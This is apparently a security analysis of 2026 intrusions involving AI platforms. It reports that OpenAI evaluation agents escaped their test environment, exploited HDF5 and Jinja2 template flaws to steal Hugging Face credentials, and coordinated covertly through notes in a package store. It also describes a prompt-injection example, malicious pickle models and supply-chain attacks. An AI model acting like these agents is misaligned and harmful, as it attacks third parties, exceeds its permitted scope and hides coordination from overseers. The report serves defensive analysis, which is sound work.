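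For the customer, the intrusion was more serious than overuse of a public service. According to OpenAI's table of events, the agents first ran code in the application at 08:30 on 9 July. Three hours later they had the highest level of permission in the container, though they could run only one command per submission. By 20:16 they had full interactive control. Bubna also said that the customer's code "had a vulnerability that was exploited". Most likely, anyone could submit code to the application, and the agents used a flaw to get more control than the owner intended.

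OpenAI's report is inconsistent about how they got in. Its main text says that the application "did not require authentication", but its table of events says that at 03:32 on 9 July agents shared an API key for CyberGym and instructions for attacking the application. The key may have been for another part of CyberGym, or the application may have accepted keys without requiring one. If the key was necessary, the case belongs under exposed credentials rather than open services. Bubna's statement supports the main text, but OpenAI has not explained the table entry.

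An open service can harm others more than its owner. The agents used the Modal container as a base for attacking Hugging Face, forwarding requests through it and publishing the results elsewhere. On 12 July they used credentials stolen from Hugging Face to connect the container to the company's VPN, the private network for its staff and machines. The container could then reach source code that Hugging Face had shielded from the public internet.

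### The disputed flaw in Ray

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI training and other heavy computing across a cluster of machines. Users submit programs, called jobs, for the cluster to run, and for years Ray accepted them without requiring a login. Anyone who could reach the part of a cluster that accepts jobs could therefore run code on it. The public CVE register lists this flaw as CVE-2023-48022 but marks the entry as disputed. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, argued that Ray is meant to run submitted code and that owners should keep it inside a closed network.

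In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that intruders had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters for months to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency, a campaign it called ShadowRay. In November 2025 it described a second campaign, in which the attackers used the clusters they had taken over to find and attack others.

Anyscale had a reasonable point, since a login adds little on a network that only trusted people can reach. But many owners did not run Ray on such a network, and a default setting should allow for how people are likely to use it. Because Anyscale did not regard the behaviour as a flaw, owners who relied on security updates would have waited in vain for one. The label "zero-day" is especially misleading here, because Anyscale knew about the behaviour before the attacks became public, and owners could have stopped them with a firewall.

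Makers and owners can also share responsibility. The notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 say that several flaws could together lead to a critical attack if the owner had enabled Anonymous Access, which lets people use the server without logging in. ToolsLib adds that this setting is off by default and not recommended for production use. JFrog accepted responsibility for fixing the flaws, but the danger also depended on the owner's choice to enable the setting. CVE-2026-82329 did not depend on such a choice, because it worked with the default settings.

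### Does a zero-day excuse the victim?

The victim of a zero-day intrusion can argue that nobody could have known about the flaw and no fix was available, so the intruder would have got in whatever the victim did, and the victim is therefore not to blame for the damage. Each step of this argument needs checking separately, and OpenAI's Artifactory server and Hugging Face's production systems are good cases to check it on.

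The kinds of flaw in Artifactory were familiar, although victims usually could not have known about the particular flaw. JFrog had published an unsafe deserialization flaw in 2022 and three critical flaws in 2024, including one that could give ordinary users administrative access and another that could let an attacker plant false content in the cache. A company running Artifactory in 2026 therefore had good reason to expect similar flaws. OpenAI had a more direct warning, because it learned on 5 July that someone had taken over its server and soon traced the takeover to its own agents' evaluations.

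There was also no fix for the flaw that the agents used from 8 July, so faster patching would have made no difference. Axios reports that OpenAI believed it had solved the problem after the earlier compromise. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. JFrog, however, concluded from the incident that the speed of repair is "the leading security factor". That may be right for the thousands of servers that strangers attacked in September, but speed helps only once someone has found and reported a flaw. JFrog also has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a cloud service that it updates for its customers. Patching still matters after a zero-day because intruders usually need more than one flaw. On 19 July, for example, the agents used the public Linux flaw.

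Segmentation, which divides a network into parts with restricted connections between them, can limit an intruder even when a server has an exploitable flaw. The intruder has to be able to send requests to the server to exploit it, and a compromised server is most useful if it can reach other valuable systems. Segmentation restricts both kinds of access. OpenAI's test machines had no direct internet access, but they shared a package server that did. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access is not enough when machines "can reach and exploit shared services". On 20 July it cut the test environment off from Artifactory, and it later removed the software from that environment.

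Segmentation makes some research harder, because researchers need packages and some tests need the web. OpenAI says it had weighed security against usefulness. One more barrier might not have stopped these agents. JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events used 3 million GPU hours, far more than most attackers could devote to one target. But an extra barrier would have slowed the agents and given OpenAI's staff another chance to notice them.

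The victim's argument is weakest on the damage that follows the first entry. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions it needs, which limits what an intruder gains by taking one over. OpenAI had given many of its test machines the same Artifactory credential, which also let agents upload files. The agents used it to leave messages for one another without exploiting any flaw.

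At Hugging Face, the agents entered through previously unknown flaws in the dataset workers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to administrative control across several clusters, largely by using credentials they found along the way. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol used one of the same flaws to enter another worker and took that machine's temporary credentials, but it did less damage because those credentials had narrow permissions. It could read information about the machine and the program running there, and Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for anything wider.

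A zero-day can therefore excuse a victim for the first entry, but not necessarily for failing to limit what the attacker did next. Hindsight makes this look easier to judge than it is, because a security team has to protect every connection and credential and learns only afterwards which one mattered. But a company can plan for unknown flaws. OpenAI says it will assume, in its new research environment, that an attacker may compromise any single machine or service, including through a flaw nobody has seen before.

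## Datasets that attack the software that opens them

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's dataset workers through flaws that anyone able to upload a dataset could have reached. The agents published a file and requested a preview of it, and the platform opened the file on a production server.

A malicious dataset is one built to attack the software that opens it. People often confuse this with training-data poisoning, which also begins with a bad dataset but does not give the attacker access to a computer.

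### Hostile files and false labels

Training-data poisoning changes what a model learns without giving the attacker access to the developer's computers. For example, someone could publish 100,000 photographs of road signs with a few thousand of the stop signs labeled as speed limits. Every program that opens the dataset would work normally, but a model trained on it may misread stop signs, which could be dangerous.

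Suppose someone publishes a table of accurate temperature readings. The file's header, which describes how the data is laid out, lists one more column and gives its location as a private file on whatever machine is reading the table. A server that follows the header will copy its own private file into the table and show it to anyone who requests the first few rows. The attacker gets the file even if nobody trains a model on the readings.

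Someone looking for poisoning would check the rows, the labels and their origin, and would miss the attack in the temperature dataset. Checking file headers wouldn't reveal the poisoned road signs. A company with a poisoned model may have to retrain it, while the owner of the server has to replace any credentials in the private file and find out who has used them. A malicious dataset can still lead to poisoning if the intruder gains permission to alter other people's data.

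### Why platforms open strangers' files

A platform that previews datasets has to open even strange files that a person could leave alone, and it usually does so before an employee has looked at them. On 11 July, a worker process exposed its secrets three minutes after the agents uploaded their first hostile dataset.

Some dataset formats and loading tools accept more than rows of data, for good reasons, but this makes previews riskier. Previewing a dataset that contains only rows, such as a simple text table, carries little risk.

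| What comes with the data | Legitimate use | What an attacker may gain |
|---|---|---|
| References to other files | Keeping a large dataset in several pieces | File disclosure |
| Templates | Writing a long address once instead of thousands of times | Code execution |
| Loading scripts | Reading data in an unusual format | Code execution |

HDF5 is a format for large scientific datasets, such as climate records and satellite observations. Its external raw storage feature lets a file's header point to other files that hold some of the data. The feature has existed since the format's first release in November 1998, according to The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*. The HDF Group, which maintains the format, designed it for scientists who trusted the files they worked with.

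*HDF5 Audit Report* (Heber and Pourmal, 2026) lists other ways an HDF5 file can affect the program reading it. For example, a file may require a plugin, or declare a table so large that the program runs out of memory allocating space for it. The HDF Group's *HDF5 beyond the file* summarises the audit's conclusion as "HDF5 input is not necessarily inert data."

### 11 July 2026, in order

The agents had first tried to make a worker request credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a rented machine can get information about itself, according to the security company Elastic. These attempts failed because Hugging Face's software checked web addresses against a list of permitted ones. But the list covered only remote addresses, not files on the worker itself, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* by the IT company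 noze.

At 03:12 UTC on 11 July, an agent built an HDF5 file that used this gap. The file's header pointed to a Linux file that lists the settings of whatever program reads it. The agent had write access to users' accounts through exposed tokens, and it uploaded the dataset at 04:35. At 04:38 the platform's preview service opened the dataset, and a worker process returned its own settings as if they were rows of data.

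The settings included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. By 05:04 the credentials were on the agents' shared message board. Agents in other test runs later repeated the technique. According to Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July, excerpted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents also obtained the worker's source code this way.

This was file disclosure, because the HDF5 software only read bytes and passed them on. The agent could choose any file the worker had permission to read, but could not make the worker do anything else.

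OpenAI has no record of its agents running a command on Hugging Face's systems during the next eleven hours, but one agent used the shared token to obtain a set of cloud-storage credentials and confirmed that they worked. OpenAI doesn't say when this happened, but its account places it before the first command. By 15:04 an agent had also used a different HDF5 technique to make a worker read past the end of the data it was meant to read and return a small piece of its memory.

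The attack that ran code used a template in a dataset description, which the agents wrote for fsspec, a public Python package that reads files from many kinds of storage. These descriptions list where the pieces of a dataset are and can contain templates, which a program called Jinja2 fills in. Jinja2 works much like a mail merge, except that the blanks can contain small expressions that it calculates.

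Template injection means getting a program to treat an attacker's text as a template and evaluate the expressions in it. Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode that limits what those expressions can reach. The worker ran it without the sandbox, so an expression in a dataset's description could reach Python's own functions and, through them, the operating system. An agent first checked, without running a command, that this would work. At 16:07 an agent ran a command, and from then on the agents could make the worker do anything its permissions allowed.

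The file disclosure probably helped with this step mainly by exposing source code. Both attacks targeted the same loader, the part of the worker that opens a dataset according to its description, and the code would have shown how the loader handled descriptions and which packages it used. This is an inference, since the agents could have studied fsspec without seeing any of Hugging Face's code. The stolen credentials mattered less for the template injection, which needed only an uploaded dataset, but they were useful for getting into other systems.

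Later that day, an agent used the template flaw to install a small control program on the workers. Every five seconds the program checked a public Hugging Face dataset for instructions, and it uploaded the results there. By 17:58 the agents were using the template injection on more workers, and they eventually ran code on 41.

Much of this activity was repeated initial access rather than lateral movement. The agents did not have to move from one worker to the next, because they could send the same kind of hostile dataset through the public entry point again.

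People could also disagree about when the agents first entered. If entry means running code, it happened at 16:07, but an investigation that started there would miss the credential theft more than eleven hours earlier. Hugging Face counts both the HDF5 file and the template as ways in. This is more useful because at 04:38 the agents had already made a production server do something it should have refused to do for them.

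### Was HDF5 at fault?

Several accounts, including a talk at the Black Hat security conference, blamed a vulnerability in HDF5. The HDF Group objected that the agents' files were valid and that its software had read them as documented. The software can open only what the program using it can open. Hugging Face's worker had access to secrets that the uploader had no right to read. It was a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

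The HDF Group has an interest in this description, but it is right about the file that the worker opened at 04:38. Installing a newer version of HDF5 would not have helped. *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* (Heber, 2026) reports that Hugging Face solved the problem by changing how its own software handles external references. Heber is the HDF Group's executive director and a co-author of the audit.

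The HDF Group's statement that the incident involved no memory-safety error in HDF5 is less convincing when applied to the whole day, because the technique from 15:04 made some program read memory it should not have read. OpenAI calls this "a distinct HDF5 technique", which leaves open whether the error was in HDF5 itself or in software that used it.

Like the disputed behaviour in Ray, HDF5's external storage works as designed but is dangerous when strangers can use it. The HDF Group accepts that "working as designed" does not end its responsibility. It is working on a setting for untrusted files that would refuse outside references by default, though this was still a proposal at the end of August. Heber and Pourmal advised anyone running a service like Hugging Face's to contain the problem within 24 hours of discovering it. They also describe a similar flaw in Keras, a neural-network library,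 that could expose files on the computer of someone who loaded a stranger's model.

Until HDF5 has such a setting, each service has to protect itself. The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* recommends rejecting external storage unless it is needed, and inspecting files for references without following them. Heber and Pourmal point out that the file, or whatever its path leads to, may change between the inspection and the moment a worker opens it, so the worker has to check again when it follows the reference.

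### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face announced most of its repairs on 16 July, and later accounts added details:

- It closed both routes through the dataset loader.
- It rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials, some of them only as a precaution.
- It set stricter rules for what may start running on its clusters.
- It blocked the metadata service for programs running in the cluster, according to noze. The agents' control program had been collecting temporary credentials from that service whenever it started on a new worker.
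- It changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Only the changes to the loader would have kept the agents out of the workers. The other measures would make a future entry less damaging or easier to notice. They are worthwhile because the loader quite likely has another flaw. The HDF Group also recommends keeping credentials away from any worker that opens strangers' files. If Hugging Face had done this before July, the agents could still have read the worker's settings at 04:38, but would have found little in them to use.

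### The end of loading scripts

Datasets on Hugging Face could once include a loading script, a Python program that fetched the data and arranged it into rows. Hugging Face's datasets library, which people use to download and open datasets, ran the script on the user's computer. The library was designed to run the dataset author's code, so an attacker did not need to find a flaw in it.

*The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* reports that Hugging Face first required users to state that they trusted a dataset's code, then dropped loading scripts altogether in version 4.0.0 of the library, in July 2025. The article is from trackr.live, a security blog that drafts its posts with AI models. In the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, a Hugging Face employee explained that the company had also switched off website previews for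 datasets with scripts "because some people were abusing it".

Known malicious scripts were rare. *Models Are Codes*, a study cited by trackr.live, monitored more than 176,000 datasets on the platform and found nine, or about one per 20,000 datasets. The rate must have been higher among datasets that had a script. Even a low rate is a risk for a platform that opens every dataset, because one malicious script is enough to compromise a worker.

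NelsonGc reported in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* that the new version, which no longer ran scripts, could not open GAIA, a well-known set of test questions for AI assistants. The reply was that nobody had yet had time to convert it. Anyone who needed GAIA in the meantime could go back to an older version of the library, which would still run scripts from any other dataset whose code they chose to trust.

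In July 2026, trackr.live warned that dropping loading scripts from the library did not prove that Hugging Face's servers had stopped running uploaders' code. It based this on Hugging Face's first statement, which listed "a remote-code dataset loader" as one of the two ways in. The company's later timeline describes the HDF5 file instead, so there is no good evidence that the agents used a loading script. But the warning was still correct, because the template injection ran an uploader's code on the servers a year after the library dropped scripts.

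Most earlier public cases of template injection in AI software involved templates stored in model files. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face's transformers library for running models handles those templates in a sandbox. The dataset workers did not have the same protection.

Hugging Face's *Releases* shows that the company added HDF5 support to the datasets library soon after it removed scripts, letting people load HDF5 files with one line of code. If the workers relied on this feature, as seems likely, Hugging Face had replaced a format that openly ran code with one whose dangers were harder to see.

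Another flaw became public on 24 July 2026, while Hugging Face was still investigating the intrusion. OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, describes how a dataset's list of file names could point the datasets library to files outside the dataset's folder. The library would then copy those files into the dataset when the user saved or published it. The flaw affected versions up to 5.0.0, and OSV rates its severity as medium, at 6.9 out of 10. It is less useful to an attacker than the flaw in the workers, because the attacker would usually have to wait for the victim to publish the dataset. But it requires no script, and the victim might publish a private file without noticing.

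### Text that instructs an AI agent

Suppose a company has an AI agent that reads new datasets and writes a short summary of each. A row in one dataset contains an instruction for any AI system reading it to include the company's passwords in its summary. The file is valid, its header doesn't point anywhere unusual, and it contains no templates. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, and it isn't obvious whether it counts as initial access.

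A row containing instructions that an agent obeys has more in common with the HDF5 file than with training-data poisoning, because the company isn't training anything and the agent's model stays the same. The agent can read the passwords and whoever wrote the row cannot, so an agent that obeys is a confused deputy. If it publishes the passwords, the result is file disclosure. If it has permission to run programs and runs one that the text asks for, the result is code execution. If it only writes a bad summary, the attacker hasn't gained access. The same row could also poison a model if another company trained one on it.

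Prompt injection is harder to prevent than template injection. Jinja2 follows fixed rules about what counts as an expression, so a programmer can switch templates off or run them in a sandbox. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, and no setting makes it reliably ignore requests in the data.

In one documented case, stored text influenced OpenAI's own agents, though no outsider used it to gain access. On 12 May 2026, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in OpenAI's package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents came across notes like this and began to write their own.

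By July the notes included working credentials and attack methods, and agents in separate test runs acted on them. One agent read the production credential taken from Hugging Face's worker and used it to get more credentials. On 13 July, agents had an attack on the package store ready but held it back while waiting for a signal from other agents.

OpenAI's own agents wrote the notes, so this was not initial access by an outsider. The agents that read them had similar tasks to the agents that wrote them, so a note about where to find a missing file was useful. A stranger's request to hand over passwords would not help an agent with its task, and a well-trained agent might refuse it. But the case shows that agents may act on text they find in storage even when nobody at the company has told them to trust it. An outsider who could write to such storage could influence the agents without attacking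 the software that opens the files.

However, agents do not act on everything they read. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation based on public evidence, found that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face. So neither attackers nor companies can rely on text to control an agent. Limiting which files an agent can read and where it can send them works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

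## Malicious models and fake repositories

Attackers usually use malicious models to compromise the computers of people who download them, whereas they use malicious datasets to compromise the servers that preview them. Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers, and a program that loads such a file runs the instructions.

A malicious model can give an attacker access to the computer of the person who downloads it, to an AI company's systems, or to the platform that hosts it. The downloader's computer may hold passwords and keys. If these include a work credential for an AI company, the attacker may use it to enter the company's systems, which is a separate intrusion. Companies also have automated systems that load new models for testing, so an attacker may not need to compromise an employee. A hosting platform is at risk when it runs the model itself, for instance to let visitors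 try it. Finding a malicious model on Hugging Face is not evidence that any of these intrusions has happened.

### How loading a model can run code

A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, which a program has to save and later rebuild. Python, the main programming language of AI research, has a built-in format for this called pickle. A pickle file can store almost any Python object because it contains a series of instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python follows when it loads the file.

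One type of instruction names a function and the values to give it. A harmless model may use this to call the function that turns stored bytes back into a table of weights. But the file's author can name almost any function available to Python, including ones that run operating-system commands. The program calls the function while loading the file, before the user has asked the model anything. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that security researchers have been publicising this danger since 2011.

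Hugging Face released an alternative format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains only the weights and a description of how to arrange them. It has no instruction for calling a function, so a loader only has to copy numbers into place.

Running a model also requires code that specifies how to combine its weights, and a new design may need code that the standard libraries don't yet contain. Developers therefore often publish Python files alongside the weights. Hugging Face's transformers library is supposed to run these files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. The code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts.

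*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. These include prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1. A user who turns on the option to run this code is trusting everyone who can change the repository, which may include a stranger who has found the author's write token.

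### The Transformers flaw CVE-2026-4372

Some versions of the Transformers library could run a stranger's code even with `trust_remote_code` off, when users expect it to run only its own. Models come with a configuration file, which lists settings such as the number of layers. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, explains that a hostile configuration file could name another repository. Transformers would then download code from that repository and run it with the user's full permissions, without a warning. This was possible because the library accepted an internal setting from the file that the file's author should not have been able to control.

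Sources disagree about which versions had the flaw. NVD and GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) list every version before 5.3.0. *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, by Pluto Security, which found the flaw, limits it to versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on computers with the optional kernels package. Pluto's range is probably right, because the company traced the flaw to a change in version 4.56.0, released on 29 August 2025. Whichever range is right, version 5.3.0 fixes the flaw.

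The difference matters more for estimating how many people were at risk. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of the kernels package. Neither figure is the number of computers, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Pluto argues that the need for kernels "concentrated rather than reduced the risk", since the package is common on machines with powerful chips and valuable cloud credentials, but it probably both concentrated the risk and reduced it.

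Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, according to Pluto Security, but NVD did not publish its entry until 24 May. For more than eleven weeks, users could install the fix but could not look up the reason for it in the main public vulnerability database. Pluto found that vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months after the fix. In a 26 May assessment included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-4372*, CISA listed exploitation as "none".

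### The fake OpenAI repository

In May 2026 attackers got a fake OpenAI model to the top of Hugging Face's trending list without using a software flaw or a pickle file. They published it at Open-OSS/privacy-filter, imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The security company HiddenLayer discovered the fake on 7 May and describes how the attack worked in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

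The attackers copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation, but changed the instructions so that users would download the repository and run a script. The script displayed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. Meanwhile, on Windows, it fetched an infostealer from another website. This step failed silently on Linux and macOS.

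The infostealer collected:

- passwords and login cookies from web browsers
- Discord account data
- cryptocurrency wallets
- keys and settings for connecting to other computers
- screenshots

A stolen login cookie can let an attacker into an account without the password or a second security check. HiddenLayer therefore advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every credential stored on it. Credentials stolen from a work computer could have let the attackers into the employer's systems, although HiddenLayer reported no such case. It also reported no sign that anyone had entered OpenAI's systems or Hugging Face's servers, and the attackers needed only OpenAI's public documents and ordinary user accounts.

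The repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considered both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", and 657 of the accounts that liked it had names matching one of two patterns typical of automatically generated accounts. A genuine download could infect a user only if they ran the script on a Windows computer, and HiddenLayer did not estimate how many people did. If the attackers generated most of the downloads, the total is weak evidence of how far a clumsy attack can spread, although Pluto later cited it for that purpose.

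Accounts of how long the repository was online give conflicting figures of 18 and 36 hours. HiddenLayer wrote that the repository took under 18 hours to reach first place on the trending list, and heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* uses the figure in the same way. HiddenLayer did not give the total time online, so 36 hours is possible, but its report does not confirm it.

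The campaign had started earlier. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, all uploaded on 24 April by one account. Their names imitated those of other popular models, including versions of Qwen and DeepSeek.

### Abandoned model names

An attacker may also be able to take over a name that people already use. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's name followed by the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after an author deleted an account, anyone could register its name and publish another model at the same address. Software that requested the old model by name would then download the new one.

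If the author has deleted the account, downloads fail until someone registers the name again, so users have a chance to notice. A takeover is harder to spot if the models have moved to a new owner. For example, a company might buy another, move the acquired company's models to a new account and delete the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address, so downloads continue to work. When an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same requests go to the attacker's model.

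Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Both still listed models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. The researchers registered some of those accounts' names, uploaded models containing their own code and deployed them through each service. On Vertex AI, the code ran in a container with limited permissions. On Azure, it gained the permissions of the endpoint, the service that answers requests to the model. The researchers described this as an initial access point into the customer's environment. An attacker could therefore break into a company through a model the company chose from its cloud provider's catalogue.

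Google has scanned for these orphaned models daily since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks their deployment. The researchers also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects, and in September 2025 they said the risk still existed. Developers can protect themselves by requesting an exact saved version of a model instead of whatever is currently at its address, or by keeping a checked copy on their own servers.

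### When the platform runs the model

In research published in 2024, Wiz tested what a malicious model could do to Hugging Face. Its researchers added code to a copy of the language model GPT-2, saved it as a pickle file and uploaded it as a private model. When they sent it a prompt through Hugging Face's Inference API, which runs models for users, their code ran on the platform's servers. Hugging Face scanned uploaded pickle files, but the API would run a model even if the scan had marked it as dangerous.

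The code ran inside a container, from which the researchers could reach the cloud provider's metadata service and obtain the identity of the underlying machine. They used that identity to read secrets associated with their own container and showed that an attacker could move laterally within the cluster. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models.

Wiz found a second weakness in Spaces. While the platform was building their application, the researchers could reach an internal store of software images that other customers also used. They could have overwritten those images to change what other customers' applications ran.

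Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues from the research, but this left open how its other systems handled the metadata service. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got temporary credentials from that service through the dataset workers. Both cases show how much damage a single container can do if it can request the machine's credentials.

Wiz found a similar problem at Replicate, another company that runs customers' models. Customers upload their own software in containers, which Replicate runs as part of its service. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that the researchers' container shared a network connection with one of Replicate's own containers. They used that connection to reach a queue of requests from many customers. By targeting a second account of their own, they showed that an attacker could read a customer's requests and alter the answers.

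Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. Replicate encrypted its internal traffic and removed some of the containers' network permissions within 24 hours, according to Plushcap's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a summary of Replicate's own post. Wiz said no customer data had been compromised. In June 2026, Unit 42 published a similar flaw involving model uploads to Vertex AI.

### How common are unsafe and malicious models?

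Many more models use an unsafe format than contain an attack. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained pickle files and 21% offered the model only as pickle. The pickle-only group included more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

Converting a model to safetensors does not necessarily remove the old file. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 98.7% of repositories kept their original PyTorch files after using Hugging Face's conversion tool. PyTorch is a widely used AI library whose standard file format relies on pickle. Users who see a safetensors file in a repository therefore still need to check which file their software loads.

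Known malicious models are rare. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites one search that found 91 among about 760,000 models, or about one in 8,400, and another that found 14 among 12,793, or about one in 900. The searches used different samples and detectors, so the difference does not show that malicious models became more common. Both counts are probably too low because they include only what the detectors caught. ModelTracer, the detector used in the second search, missed almost half the malicious files in a later test by Kellas and colleagues.

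### How well scanners work

That test used 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle models. Some of the malicious ones were real, and researchers had made the others. In November 2026, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* reported results for more tools on the same files. The table combines figures from both papers. The first four tools are scanners, which warn about suspicious files, and the last two are restricted loaders, which refuse instructions not on an approved list.

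| Tool | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Harmless files flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | 40 | 0 |
| ModelShield | 37 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 |

Another scanner, ModelAudit, missed only two of the malicious files. Differences of one or two files mean little because the later paper identified at least one file in the malicious set as mislabelled. The number of missed files is also meaningless without the number of false alarms. A tool called DynaHug caught every malicious file by flagging all 336 files.

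Even a modest rate of false alarms is a serious problem when malicious models are rare. Suppose a platform scans 100,000 pickle models, of which 110 are malicious, close to the higher of the two rates above. If ModelScan performed as it did in the test, it would flag about 98 of the malicious models and more than 6,300 harmless ones. Blocking every flagged model would anger thousands of legitimate users, but merely displaying warnings would teach people to ignore them.

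Hugging Face uses several scanners and shows the most severe verdict, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). One scanner can therefore catch what another misses, but users also see the false alarms from all of them. After a researcher found malicious pickle models on the platform in January 2025, Hugging Face quickly removed them and updated PickleScan to detect similar files, CyberScoop reported.

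The scanners in the table examine model files, so a clean result is little evidence that the rest of a repository is safe. Siddiq and colleagues ran ModelScan, PickleScan and ModelAudit on repositories with custom code, and none reported anything in the code that would run when a user loaded the model. Conventional code-checking tools found weaknesses in that code, though many were minor programming faults and not signs of an attack.

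Restricted loaders avoid the need to recognise an attack, but they also block some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues found that PyTorch's loader would reject a model in 15.4% of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories they checked. Some software libraries, such as the language-processing library flair, turn the protection off so that their models will load. Hugging Face's scanner also warns about a harmless flair model with more than a million downloads, so users have to decide whether to ignore the warning.

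### Would safe file formats solve the problem?

Hugging Face has urged developers to replace pickle with safetensors, and Kellas and colleagues report that almost all malicious models on the platform use pickle. Abandoning pickle would therefore block the method attackers are known to have used most often in model files, but it would have stopped only some of the attacks described here.

| Case | What ran the attacker's code | Would safetensors have stopped it? |
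|---|---|---|
| Wiz's test of Hugging Face's Inference API | A pickle file | Yes, if the service had refused pickle |
| Wiz's test of Replicate | Software in a container | No |
| CVE-2026-4372 | Code named in a configuration file | No |
| Fake OpenAI repository | A script the user started | No |
| Abandoned model names | Whatever the new owner uploaded | Only if the software also refused pickle and custom code |

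Other formats that developers adopt for safety can have flaws too. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* demonstrated attacks through files for Keras and for Skops, a tool for sharing models without ordinary pickle. Preparing a model for use can also be dangerous. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in Transformers that let an attacker run code when someone converted a malicious checkpoint, a saved copy of a model.

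A safetensors file can also hold the weights of a model trained to behave badly, so the format does not guarantee that the model's answers are trustworthy.

It is safest for a platform to assume that any model may run hostile code. Wiz recommended running untrusted models in a sandbox, and Hugging Face said in 2024 that it had tightened the separation between the areas where it runs models and the rest of its systems. Hugging Face chose not to ban pickle at the time because so many people used it, but did not rule out ending support later. In March 2025, repositories that offered only pickle files were still downloaded more than 400 million times a month.

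## Compromised packages, suppliers and contractors

In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker gets in through a package, tool or supplier that the victim already trusts. This can happen without anyone at the victim company making a mistake at the time, because its computers may install new versions of a package automatically.

An attack through a software package usually follows this order:

1. The attacker takes over a maintainer's account, or the build system that tests a package and publishes new versions.
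2. The attacker publishes a version with hostile code under the package's real name.
3. A computer at the victim company installs it.
4. The hostile code collects passwords, keys and tokens from that computer and sends them to the attacker.
5. The attacker uses those credentials to enter the company's other systems.

The attacker gains initial access at the third step, when hostile code first runs on one of the company's computers, but the company may notice nothing until the fifth. If some of the stolen credentials belong to people who maintain other packages, the attacker can start again with those packages. *Incident Report* (2026), from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, describes this as a cycle that continues as long as it yields more credentials.

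Attackers used the same method in 2024, when they compromised the automated build process of Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, and then the token used to publish the package. PyPI found that they had not relied on any flaw in the registry itself.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a single way to reach hundreds of language models. Its compromise in March 2026 began with Trivy, a security scanner. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces a campaign by a group called TeamPCP from Trivy on 19 March to LiteLLM on 24 March. In between, the campaign spread through packages on npm (the main JavaScript registry) and a tool from the security company Checkmarx. It reached Telnyx, another Python package, on 27 March.

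LiteLLM used Trivy to check its own code for weaknesses. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, give three reasons in *Security Townhall Updates* why this let the attackers in. The build system did not specify a version of Trivy, so it could pick up a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases, which the scanner could read but did not need. Dholakia and Jaff presented this as their understanding while an outside investigation continued.

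The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They bypassed LiteLLM's release process and did not change its source code on GitHub. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the hostile code searched computers for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. Some affected users may not have chosen to install LiteLLM, because other packages install it as a component.

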